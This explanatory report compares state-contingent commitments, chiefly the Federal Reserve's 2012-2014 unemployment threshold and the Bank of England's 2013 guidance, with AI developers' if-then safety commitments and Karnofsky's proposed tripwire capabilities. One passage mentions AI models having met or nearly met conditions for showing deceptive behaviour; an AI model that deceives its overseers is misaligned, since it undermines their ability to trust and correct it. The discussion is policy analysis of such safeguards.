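# State-contingent commitments outside AI and how their thresholds fared

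## What is a state-contingent commitment, and why write one?

A driver can promise to change a car's tyres every five years, however far the car has travelled, or when the tread wears down to 3 millimetres. The first promise is a date-based commitment, which starts on a calendar date or runs until one. The second is a state-contingent commitment, a promise to act or not to act that depends on a stated condition of the world rather than a date. Central banks have made such promises about interest rates, governments about epidemic restrictions, reactor operators about when they will shut a plant down, and stock exchanges about when they will halt trading. Since 2023, AI companies have also made them about the safeguards they will have in place if their systems acquire dangerous abilities.

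Any state-contingent commitment can be described by five parts. The indicator is the quantity measured, here the depth of the tread. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which what the committed party may or must do changes, here 3 millimetres. The required action is to fit new tyres, and the time needed to act is however long the garage takes to get the right ones. The fifth part is the party that may revise the rule. A driver who made the promise alone can lower the threshold to 2 millimetres, but a driver under a legal minimum has to persuade a legislature to change it.

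A trigger is a threshold whose crossing obliges someone to take a specified action, with no further decision. Crossing other thresholds need not oblige anyone to do anything. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, relied heavily on this distinction after it promised in December 2012 to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and inflation stayed in check. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), its chair, Ben Bernanke, calls the numbers "thresholds, not triggers". Once unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, the Fed's rate-setting committee would start to consider a rise, but it could decide against one. The unemployment threshold therefore restricted the Fed only while unemployment was above 6.5 percent. The San Francisco Fed, one of the system's regional banks, listed as a drawback of numerical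 thresholds that markets might misread them as triggers or as the committee's long-run goals.

A threshold can fail in two ways. It can trigger action when nothing is wrong, as when a car driven only slowly to the shops on dry roads has its tread wear down to 3 millimetres. It can also fail to trigger action when something is wrong. Rubber hardens and cracks with age, so an old tyre on a car that is rarely driven can have deep tread and still be dangerous. Changing the number reduces one error but increases the other, since a limit of 4 millimetres prevents more skids but also discards more tyres that are still safe to use. No tread limit can catch the cracked rubber, because the indicator, tread depth, does not measure it.

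People can also disagree about whether a crossed threshold was a false alarm. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines a rule somebody might have written in 2020 that would pause AI development if a system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It points out that AI models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and concludes that companies should now pause. A reader who sees the same models in everyday use and no catastrophe will conclude that the 2020 rule would have given a false alarm. Both accept that the threshold was crossed, but that doesn't settle whether a pause is warranted.

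### Letting the rule adjust itself

One reason to write a state-contingent commitment is that unexpected events can make a fixed date obsolete. The Fed ran into this problem in 2011 and 2012. Its interest rate was already near zero, so it tried to help the economy with forward guidance, which is a central bank's public statement about the future path of its rate. If people expect low rates for years, long-term borrowing becomes cheaper today. Keen, Richter and Throckmorton recount in *Forward Guidance and the State of the Economy* that the Fed said in August 2011 that low rates would be warranted at least through mid-2013. It changed the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and by September 2012 the date was mid-2015.

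When the Fed announced a later date for liftoff, the first rise in its interest rate after a period near zero, the public couldn't tell whether the committee had become gloomier about the economy or had decided to provide more support with the same outlook. A firm deciding whether to borrow and expand would want to know which. Yellen (2012), then the Fed's vice chair, described this problem in *Revolution and Evolution in Central Bank Communications* and favoured replacing the date with the economic conditions that would have to hold before liftoff. Bad data would then lead investors to expect a later liftoff, and long-term rates would fall, giving the economy some support before the committee had even met. Yellen called this "a kind of automatic stabilizer". Bernanke gave the same reason when the Fed made the switch. He explained that a surprise would in principle require a new date but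 not necessarily new thresholds, because markets could adjust by "looking at their own forecasts" (Treasury & Risk, *Bernanke Wields New Tools*, 2012).

Boneva, Harrison and Waldron (2015), three economists at the Bank of England, work through the argument in *Threshold-based forward guidance*. In their model, a large fall in demand has pushed the interest rate to its floor and caused a deep slump. The central bank wants to minimise a loss that in each period equals π² + λy², where π is the distance of inflation from its normal level, y is the gap between actual output and what the economy can sustain, and λ is the weight on output. It cannot cut the rate any further, but it can promise to keep the rate at the floor for longer than people expected, which raises expected inflation and so lowers the real cost of borrowing now.

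The economists compared a promise that runs for a fixed number of periods with one that ends when inflation or the output gap reaches a threshold. The fixed promise supplies too much stimulus if the economy recovers early and too little if a second shock arrives, so inflation and output both swing more widely. The threshold promise ends sooner in an early recovery and lasts longer in a longer slump. It is also easier to keep. If the economy recovers early, a central bank that promised a fixed period has a strong incentive to break its word, whereas a threshold promise has already ended by then.

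This is a good argument, but the economists acknowledge its limits. Their model assumes that the public fully believes the promise, and they say the exercise falls well short of evaluating what the Fed and the Bank of England did. The thresholds also have to permit some overshoot of the bank's targets, or the promise adds nothing. The bank has to explain what its threshold condition means as well as publish the numbers, because such a condition has many possible meanings. In the model, reaching the threshold ends the promise, whereas the Fed's committee had kept its discretion over what to do at that point.

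### Agreeing without agreeing about the future

Suppose two people share a car. One thinks the tyres will last a decade and the other thinks they will be bald by Christmas. They won't agree on a date for replacing them, but they can agree to do it when the tread wears down to 3 millimetres, because each expects that to happen at about the time they already think is sensible.

Advocates of thresholds for AI have relied on this from the start. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early proposal for what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes them as meant to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Its original wording, in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, offered measurement as an alternative to "arguing over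 the likelihood of future dangers".

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, made the fullest case for it a year later at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes an if-then commitment as a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to achieve this. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. The more common term is capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are called for.

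In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In a footnote, he suggests that "substantial" could mean above 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from extracting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep such a model until it can, which in practice probably means pausing further development when warning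 signs appear.

Karnofsky calls such a commitment an "appealing compromise" between people who think the capability could arrive imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it comes at all. The first group expects important safeguards soon, while the second expects to pay for little beyond some tests. He also thinks a commitment helps designers of evaluations (tests of what a model can do) know what to test for, gives a company's safety teams a goal to staff up for, and lets companies try out rules that regulators might later adopt.

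Karnofsky made this compromise himself. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on advancing AI. He settled for conditional pauses because he thought far more people could support them, and because agreeing on some conditions does not rule out adding others later. He discloses that he is married to the president of the AI developer Anthropic and has a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

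The parties to a state-contingent commitment still have to agree on what should trigger action. The two car owners have to agree that 3 millimetres is a sensible limit, and the two sides of the AI debate have to agree that the capability would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. Karnofsky himself allows that tight control of materials such as synthetic DNA might make these weapons infeasible even with expert advice. Someone confident of that has no reason to sign, whenever they expect the capability to arrive.

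The sceptic's expectation that the commitment will demand little also depends on the threshold not triggering early, and Karnofsky's version tends to trigger early. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build a real weapon, so testers use easier tasks. A model that fails an easy task is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests show that the tripwire is relatively near but not yet clearly present. A buffer causes more false alarms but fewer missed tripwires. Some could still be missed, since a model may have an ability that only better prompting or further training would bring out, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule a tripwire out.

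His second paper goes further into where the lines should fall. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to far more damaging weapons of that kind;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
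- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself.

To qualify, a capability must be linked to a plausible threat, need safeguards that are hard to build, and carry either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. It must also be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Finally, it must be a capability that "might emerge relatively soon".

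He thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting than by this method. He does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he wants regulation in the end. By February 2026, when he was working at Anthropic, he had become more doubtful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he writes that binding commitments had proved harder to get right than he had thought, and that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross.

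### Which prediction does a threshold remove?

Two kinds of prediction are relevant to the tyre rule. A timing forecast is a prediction of when the indicator will reach the threshold, such as "The tread will reach 3 millimetres next spring." A conditional prediction is a prediction of what will follow if the indicator reaches a given value, such as "Below 3 millimetres this car will take dangerously long to stop in the rain." A driver can follow the rule without a timing forecast, but without some belief about braking in the rain, there would be no reason to pick 3 millimetres over 1 or 5.

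A threshold seems to remove the need to forecast timing while keeping the conditional prediction, but both points need checking against real cases. Bernanke's remark about markets and "their own forecasts" suggests that the Fed's thresholds left investors to forecast the timing, which they continued to do. An indicator can also be a forecast itself. The inflation condition in the Fed's promise, for example, referred to projected inflation.

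Timing also matters because acting takes time. Suppose tyres become dangerous at 2 millimetres and the garage needs a month to get new ones. A driver who orders at 2 millimetres spends a month on dangerous tyres, so the threshold must be higher by at least the tread lost in a month. In general, if the indicator can move towards danger by as much as r per month and the action takes L months, the threshold must be at least r × L short of the danger point. Choosing r requires a forecast, although only L months ahead. This is trivial for tyres, but for AI, L may be years and nobody knows r. In Karnofsky's own description of a company preparing for a tripwire, the company estimates that the capability will arrive in "N years" and staffs its teams to match. He also requires that a tripwire be something that might emerge soon, so a judgement about timing helps decide which thresholds people write.

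Some conditional predictions have been tested far more thoroughly than others. Engineers can repeatedly test how a car brakes on worn tyres, but no one has seen what happens when a model with Karnofsky's tripwire capability goes into wide use. He concedes that judgement calls about likelihood will always play a large part. Developers recognise this uncertainty too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that deliberately leaves safeguards for some capabilities undecided, partly because evidence may show, by the time a model reaches them, that the stricter standard is unnecessary.

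AI developers have only a short record with such policies, since the first of them published theirs in late 2023. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), legislation including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly requires thresholds. Central banking, pandemic planning, reactor regulation and stock exchanges have longer records. In each field, people wrote the rule down before the event and measured the indicator, and the later revisions are public. The fields also differ in ways that ought to matter. A share index moves by the second and an exchange can stop trading almost at once, while unemployment figures come out monthly and interest rate changes take a long time to work through the economy. A central bank's committee can rewrite its guidance at its next meeting, but a reactor's operator needs the regulator's consent to change a limit in its licence.

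This report covers four fields picked by hand, so it cannot yield a success rate. No one has a complete register of state-contingent commitments from which to draw a fair sample, and thresholds that people crossed, moved or fought over are far better documented than those no indicator came near. It is also unclear what counts as success, because an authority that abandons a threshold may be breaking its word or may have learned that the number was wrong.

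## Why did the Federal Reserve drop its unemployment threshold in 2014?

The Federal Reserve adopted an unemployment threshold of 6.5 percent in December 2012, when the latest unemployment figure was 7.7 percent. It withdrew the threshold in March 2014, when the figure was 6.7 percent, still above the threshold. It then kept its interest rate near zero for another 21 months.

### Promising low rates later

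A central bank normally fights a slump by cutting its short-term interest rate. It can't cut far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. The Fed reached it in December 2008, when it set its rate between 0 and 0.25 percent.

Forward guidance can still lower longer-term rates, because these depend on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be over the life of the loan. Suppose the short-term rate is zero this year and lenders expect 2 percent next year. A two-year loan will then cost roughly 1 percent a year, the average of the two. If the central bank persuades lenders that next year's rate will also be zero, the two-year rate falls to about zero today, even though the bank has not changed its current rate.

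Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish two kinds of forward guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, is a forecast. The central bank tells the public how it expects the economy to develop and what it will probably do in response, but it remains free to do something else. Odyssean guidance is a commitment, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The bank promises to keep its rate at zero for longer than economic conditions will require, and the prospect of a later boom encourages people to spend now.

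A central bank that makes an Odyssean promise to keep rates low will be tempted to break it once the slump is over. By then the economy has already benefited, because people believed the promise and borrowed and spent during the slump. Keeping the promise would now only bring a stretch of inflation higher than the bank would like, and nothing but its reputation stops it from raising its rate early. If the public foresees this, it won't believe the promise in the first place.

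The Fed's date-based guidance could be read as either a forecast or a commitment, so each new date was hard to interpret. Campbell and colleagues found evidence that forecasters tended to treat the Fed's statements as news about the economy. For the period from February 1994 to June 2007, they compared unexpected moves in interest-rate futures after Fed statements with later changes in private forecasts. When a statement hinted at higher rates, forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raised their inflation forecasts. If they had seen the hint purely as tighter policy, they should have predicted more unemployment. They seem to have assumed that the Fed had noticed some strength in the economy that they had missed. For the years after the financial crisis, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether forecasters reacted the same way.

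### Where 6.5 percent came from

Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He had proposed a state-contingent commitment in a September 2011 speech, published by the Chicago Fed as *The Fed's Dual Mandate Responsibilities and Challenges Facing U.S. Monetary Policy*, when unemployment was 9.1 percent. The Fed is legally required to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, and Evans thought his colleagues were paying too little attention to jobs.

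He started from the same kind of loss function as the Bank of England economists' model, with the Fed's 2 percent inflation goal written in:

L = (π − 2)² + λ(y − y*)²

Here π is actual inflation and y − y* is the output gap. Evans set λ, the weight on output, at ¼, which he considered conservative. A rule of thumb known as Okun's law holds that each point of excess unemployment goes with two points of lost output. Two squared is four, and a quarter of four is one, so the weights come out equal:

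L = (π − 2)² + (u − 6)²

The 6 is Evans's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, the rate the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. Unemployment of 9 percent gives a loss of 9, the same as inflation of 5 percent. Evans said that any central banker facing 5 percent inflation would act as if "their hair was on fire", and should feel the same about the job market.

He then suggested that the Fed promise to hold its rate near zero until unemployment fell to 7.5 percent or even 7, as long as medium-term inflation stayed below 3 percent. His formula gives a penalty of 1 for 3 percent inflation, the same as for the 1 percent inflation the country had recently had, and 2.25 for 7.5 percent unemployment. His limits therefore still allowed a bigger miss on unemployment than on inflation, and he said an even lower unemployment threshold would be reasonable.

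This arithmetic requires an estimate of the natural rate, which nobody can observe, but not a forecast of timing. If the natural rate were 5 percent instead of 6, the squared gap at 7.5 percent unemployment would be 6.25 instead of 2.25, and a central banker with Evans's priorities would want a much lower threshold.

Evans called his numbers "triggers". Campbell and colleagues describe his "7/3" rule as a pledge to begin raising the rate if unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3 percent. By November 2012 he had decided that 7 percent was too cautious. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Evans* (2012), he now wanted triggers of 6.5 percent unemployment and 2.5 percent inflation, and he thought unemployment would very probably reach its trigger first.

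The Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body, made the decision. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) for October record a staff presentation that simulated the effects of various thresholds. Many participants liked the idea of numerical thresholds. Others preferred a careful description in words, and several worried that thresholds would give the impression that the Committee watched only a couple of statistics. Participants also left open whether the thresholds should apply to actual or projected inflation and unemployment.

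### The promise of 12 December 2012

The Committee answered that question differently for the two variables. In the Federal Reserve's statement of 12 December 2012, it said it "currently anticipates" that a rate of 0 to 0.25 percent will be appropriate at least as long as:

- unemployment remains above 6.5 percent;
- the projection for inflation between one and two years ahead is no more than half a point above the 2 percent goal;
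- longer-term expectations of inflation "continue to be well anchored".

The government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so anyone can check whether it is above 6.5 percent. The inflation indicator is a forecast. Oil prices could push actual inflation to 4 percent without crossing the threshold, provided the Committee expected the jump to fade. Using a forecast protects the rule from noisy monthly figures but makes it harder for outsiders to follow. Amarnath and Joshi, who reviewed the episode in 2020 for the policy group Employ America, complain that each Committee member has a different theory of inflation, so investors could hardly know what the Committee would project. The third condition has no numerical threshold.

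The promise applied only while all three conditions were met. The Committee also reserved the right to consider other information, including financial developments and further measures of the labour market.

The Committee then added that it viewed the thresholds as "consistent with its earlier date-based guidance", which in the autumn had pointed to mid-2015. The two could be consistent only if the Committee expected unemployment to take until about mid-2015 to reach 6.5 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for December, several participants thought this consistency would smooth the transition from the date to the thresholds. It probably did reassure investors that the Fed had not changed its mind. But it also meant that the Fed, in the same paragraph that replaced the date with a condition, told the public when it expected the condition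 to be met.

The promise was partly Odyssean and partly Delphic. The Committee's willingness to accept projected inflation of up to 2.5 percent was Odyssean in spirit, since it meant tolerating inflation above its goal for the sake of jobs. The phrase "currently anticipates" was Delphic, because it is the language of a forecast. Eleven members voted for the statement. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, voted against it because he opposed both the Fed's bond purchases and the new wording on interest rates. Evans, who had proposed the threshold, had no vote that year.

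### The forecast and what happened

On the same day, the Federal Reserve published the projections of all nineteen participants. The central projections below exclude the three highest and three lowest. The outcomes are averages of the official monthly figures for the last quarter of each year, the same basis as the projections.

| Last quarter of | Central projections, December 2012 | Lowest and highest projection | Outcome |
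| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 7.4 to 7.7 percent | 6.9 to 7.8 percent | about 7.0 percent |
| 2014 | 6.8 to 7.3 percent | 6.1 to 7.4 percent | about 5.7 percent |
| 2015 | 6.0 to 6.6 percent | 5.7 to 6.8 percent | about 5.0 percent |

In December 2013, the unemployment rate was 6.7 percent, a level that the central projections had put a year or more away. By the end of 2014, it was lower than even the most optimistic participant had projected.

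Unemployment fell much faster than expected even though the economy wasn't booming. In December 2012, the Committee's central projections for 2013 were growth of 2.3 to 3.0 percent and inflation of 1.3 to 2.0 percent. A year later, Bernanke gave the Committee's new figures for 2013 at the Federal Reserve's press conference. They put growth at 2.2 to 2.3 percent, the bottom of the earlier range, and inflation at 0.9 to 1.0 percent, below its earlier range. If a boom had caused the early fall in unemployment, the forecasting error need not have harmed the threshold, which would have ended the promise sooner, as its supporters wanted.

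Part of the explanation is how statisticians define unemployment. The rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the labour force, which consists of those people plus everyone who has a job. If 8 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 8 percent. If one of the 8 gives up looking, there are 7 unemployed in a labour force of 99, and the rate drops to about 7.1 percent even though nobody has found a job.

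Labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was falling throughout this period. Amarnath and Joshi attribute much of the fall in unemployment in 2013 to people leaving the labour force rather than to faster hiring. Employers were also hiring, and Bernanke counted about 2.9 million new jobs since September 2012. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job helps separate the two effects, because it does not change when a jobless person stops looking. According to Amarnath and Joshi, this measure took about a year longer than the unemployment rate to show the same improvement.

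When the Committee adopted the threshold, it knew that unemployment could fall because people left the labor force. The December 2012 minutes note that a drop in participation accounted for part of the previous month's fall in unemployment. Nobody knew how far participation would drop or how much it mattered, and meeting participants were still debating this fifteen months later. If most of those who had left were retiring baby boomers, they would not come back, and 6.5 percent unemployment meant roughly as much slack (idle workers who could take jobs without pushing up inflation) as it had in the past. If they were discouraged workers, many would return when jobs became easier to find, and the economy had a good deal more slack.

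The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2014) for March record the disagreement over how well the unemployment rate measured slack in the labour market. Several participants concluded that slack might be considerably greater than the rate indicated, because labour force participation was low, many people had been out of work for a long time and many part-timers wanted full-time jobs. A couple of others thought ageing explained most of the fall in participation. They also noted that broader measures of unemployment, which count some people in these groups, had fallen about as much as the standard one.

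Janet Yellen, who succeeded Bernanke as chair in February 2014, leaned towards the first group but accepted that it was hard to be sure. One of her strongest pieces of evidence was that wages were rising by about 2 percent a year, when she would have expected 3 to 4 percent in a healthy economy. If workers had been scarce, employers should have been bidding up wages.

### From "well past the time" to no number

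The Committee first changed the wording in December 2013, when unemployment was 7 percent. It kept the 6.5 percent threshold but added that it would probably hold its policy rate near zero "well past the time" that unemployment fell below that level, especially if projected inflation stayed under 2 percent. When a reporter asked why the Committee had not just picked a lower number, Bernanke answered that unemployment was the best single indicator of the labour market, good enough to mark the point at which the Committee would start looking at everything else. It then wanted to consider hiring, resignations, vacancies, participation and wages, and no single unemployment rate could reflect all of them.

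By then the participants' projections showed a gap of about a year between unemployment reaching 6.5 percent and the first rate increase. Many expected unemployment to reach that level around the end of 2014, and 15 of the 17 expected no rate increase before 2015. The Federal Reserve's January 2014 statement included the threshold and the "well past" sentence in the same paragraph, so an investor who read all of it would have learned that the Committee did not expect to act when unemployment crossed 6.5 percent.

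The Committee discussed the problem by videoconference on 4 March. Participants agreed that the threshold "was becoming outdated", according to minutes that Treasury & Risk's *Federal Reserve Plays Down Own Forecasts for Rate* (2014) quotes, but they took no decision that day. Two weeks later they met in person and considered several options:

- One participant wanted to keep the threshold for now, because removing it before unemployment reached 6.5 percent might look like a signal that rates would rise sooner.
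- Another wanted new thresholds of 5.5 percent for unemployment and 2.25 percent for projected inflation.
- A few wanted a promise to keep rates low for as long as projected inflation remained persistently below 2 percent.
- Most wanted to replace the numbers with a description of the factors that the Committee would weigh.

The Federal Open Market Committee voted eight to one to drop the threshold in its statement of 19 March 2014. It said it would instead assess progress, "both realized and expected", towards maximum employment and 2 percent inflation, using a wide range of information. It expected to keep the rate near zero for "a considerable time" after its bond purchases ended, and said the new guidance did not change its policy intentions. The Committee needed nobody else's consent to make the change.

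At the press conference after the March 2014 decision, Yellen said the Committee believed the threshold had been effective, but unemployment was about to cross it and the public wanted to know how the Committee would decide what to do after that (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). With unemployment above 6.5 percent, the economy was so far from full employment that the Committee "wouldn't dream of" raising rates unless inflation became a serious concern. The unemployment rate, though a rough indicator, was enough to show that. Closer to the goal, the Committee would need many more indicators to judge how much slack remained.

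Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, was the lone dissenter and explained his vote in *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014). Inflation was near 1 percent and had been drifting down, and he thought guidance with no clear plan for raising it suggested that the Committee found this acceptable. He also thought the new wording gave the public little idea of what maximum employment looked like or how fast the Committee wanted to get there, and that this uncertainty held back the economy. He would have promised to keep the rate unchanged at least until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, as long as the outlook for inflation one to two years ahead remained below 2.25 percent and low rates did not endanger financial stability.

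By June 2014, unemployment was 6.3 percent. At that month's press conference, a reporter said the Fed "blew through" its unemployment target (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). Yellen said part of the fall in unemployment probably reflected "shadow unemployment", people who had given up looking for work and might come back. The Fed did not raise interest rates until 16 December 2015, when the latest unemployment figure was 5.0 percent.

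### Did the threshold fail?

In *Which Fed Guidance Should We Believe?*, written at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2014, Steil and Walker called the threshold a flop, judging it by the Fed's stated purpose of helping the public see how the timing of the first rate rise would shift if the economy departed from expectations. In late 2012, markets expected that rise in mid-2015. Unemployment then fell much faster than the Fed had forecast, so under the threshold investors should have expected an earlier rise. Instead they came to expect one in late 2015, and the Fed did nothing to correct them. Steil and Walker also note that in June 2013 Bernanke had indicated that the Fed's bond purchases could end when unemployment hit 7 percent, but the Fed was only starting to reduce them when the rate was 6.7 percent.

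This is good evidence that the threshold did not produce the automatic adjustment that Yellen and Bernanke had hoped for in 2012, but weaker evidence that it misled anyone. The Committee had ruled out a rate rise while unemployment was above 6.5 percent but had not said how long it would wait afterwards. Inflation had also come in below forecast, which was a reason to wait longer. The investors were right, since the Fed did wait until late 2015 to raise rates.

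The case for calling the threshold a success is that it never obliged the Fed to raise rates. If the Fed had adopted the stricter form of Evans's 2011 proposal, a trigger that required it to begin raising rates once unemployment fell below 7 percent, it would have had to start in early 2014 or publicly break its promise. Inflation was then near 1 percent, and millions of people were still out of work. Because the Committee had set only a threshold, it could leave the rate unchanged without breaking its word.

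Both sides of the March 2014 vote agreed that the threshold had worked while it was in place. Kocherlakota wrote that it had been "highly effective at shaping market expectations", and Yellen said much the same. They were judging their own institution's policy, but the Fed's survey of big bond dealers before the March meeting is consistent with their view. The dealers' expectations for interest rates had hardly changed since January, and most already expected the Committee to revise its guidance.

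Long-term rates did jump in the summer of 2013, after the Fed hinted that it would reduce its bond purchases. Yellen thought the hints had probably helped cause the jump, and that investors who had borrowed heavily to buy bonds had made it worse. The unemployment threshold did not concern bond purchases, so the episode is little evidence for or against it.

Fortune's *The Fed doesn't care about the unemployment rate anymore* (Matthews, 2014) reported that dropping the threshold seemed to catch markets off guard. Stocks and government bonds fell, which ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Changes Interest Rate Policy, Linking to Wider Data Range* (2014) linked to new projections in which more officials expected the federal funds rate to reach at least 1 percent by the end of 2015. At the press conference, a reporter asked Yellen how long "a considerable time" was. She said it was hard to define but "probably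 means something on the order of around six months". Since she expected the bond purchases to end that autumn, this suggested a first rate increase in the spring of 2015.

Kocherlakota blamed the vagueness of the new guidance. In remarks reproduced in ForexLive's *Kocherlakota criticizes vague forward guidance* (2014), he said that without specifics, investors were "just grasping for scraps of information everywhere". Nine days after the meeting, a panel of outside economists advising the New York Fed, including Michael Woodford and Christopher Sims, gave him partial support. According to the New York Fed's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Advisory Panel* (2014), the panellists thought the 6.5 percent threshold had become less effective and were not surprised to see it go, but they were surprised that the new wording changed what investors expected. They thought the wording and the new projections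 together had created the impression that the Fed might tighten sooner. The wording, the projections and the "six months" remark all came within a couple of hours, so no one can say how much of the reaction was due to dropping the number.

Studies of forward guidance as a whole don't isolate the threshold's effect either. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) compares what the Fed did with what would have happened if it had followed an interest-rate rule. It finds that the rule would have done better in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, however, the Fed's Odyssean guidance appears to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to the goal. That improvement began under the date-based guidance, more than a year before the Fed adopted the threshold, so it can't be evidence that numerical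 thresholds work better than dates.

Amarnath and Joshi call the threshold a "qualified success" but think it used the wrong indicator. They think the Committee should have switched to the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs or, failing that, lowered the 6.5 percent threshold during 2013, when participation was falling and prices showed no sign of a tight labour market. They believe the early end of the guidance helped push up the dollar and slow the economy between 2014 and 2016. This is hard to establish because the Fed did not raise rates until the end of 2015. Even Kocherlakota's 5.5 percent threshold would have expired before then, since unemployment fell below it in the first half of 2015. A lower threshold could have helped only by persuading investors in 2014 that rates would stay low. That is possible, but dealers' expectations that March suggest that many already believed it.

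In December 2012, the Committee expected unemployment to reach 6.5 percent at about the time it would want to raise the rate, and 13 of the 19 participants expected the first increase to come in 2015. The forecast of when unemployment would reach 6.5 percent was wrong by about a year. That error alone should not have mattered, because the threshold was meant to cope with errors in timing. But when unemployment reached 6.5 percent, wages and inflation were so weak that the Committee wanted to wait another year and a half before raising the rate. It had needed a better idea of what the economy would be like at 6.5 percent, and the disagreement over labor force participation shows that it still lacked one as unemployment neared that level.

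The date that the Fed abandoned in 2012 held up better than the unemployment threshold that replaced it. Its last date-based guidance was that low rates would probably be warranted "at least through mid-2015", and it began raising rates about six months after that. The date held up partly by luck. Unemployment fell faster than the Committee expected, but the level of unemployment at which it was willing to raise rates also fell, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

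## How did the Bank of England's threshold and the Federal Reserve's 2020 conditions fare?

The Bank of England adopted an unemployment threshold in August 2013, while the Fed's was still in force. Unemployment crossed the Bank's threshold about two and a half years earlier than in its central forecast. The Fed made another state-contingent commitment in September 2020, with stricter conditions than in 2012. It kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was close to 7 percent.

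### Seven percent in Britain

Mark Carney had been governor of the Bank of England for about five weeks when he announced the policy. In a letter to George Osborne, the finance minister, Carney (2013) wrote that the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the Bank's interest rate, intended not to raise it from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. It was then 7.8 percent. In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the committee listed three "knockouts", any one of which would end the promise early:

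- the committee thought it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be 2.5 percent or higher, at least half a point above its target;
- medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored";
- the Financial Policy Committee, a separate body at the Bank, judged that low interest rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

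The third knockout let a second committee cancel the first one's promise, a power nobody had under the Fed's 2012 guidance. The two policies were alike in other ways. The inflation indicator was a forecast, and 7 percent was a threshold, not a trigger. Carney called it a "way station" at which the committee would reassess the economy. The Bank did not intend an Odyssean promise either. Boneva and colleagues quote Charles Bean, then a deputy governor, who thought that a committee of individual voters with regular turnover could not credibly bind its future members.

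Carney said he used unemployment because it was a reliable and familiar statistic, and because he thought the threshold would work whether or not productivity recovered. British output was still more than 3 percent below its peak before the financial crisis, but firms had shed fewer workers than they normally would in such a slump, so output per worker was unusually low, and nobody knew whether it would recover.

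Suppose customers want 3 percent more goods each year. If each worker also produces 3 percent more, firms can meet the demand without hiring. Unemployment stays high, the economy can grow without pushing up prices, and the interest rate stays low. If productivity does not grow, firms have to hire, unemployment falls quickly and the promise ends sooner, as it should when the economy is running out of spare workers. Carney concluded that the threshold was "robust to this uncertainty".

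The committee still published a forecast that, with the interest rate held at 0.5 percent, unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. Unemployment fell to 7.6 percent in the three months to September 2013, 7.4 percent in the three months to October and 7.1 percent in the three months to November. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, also expected a slower fall. As late as December, OBR (2013) forecast that unemployment would reach 7 percent in the second quarter of 2015. The rate dropped below 7 percent in February 2014, and the August guidance "ceased to apply", as the Bank of England (2014) put it that May.

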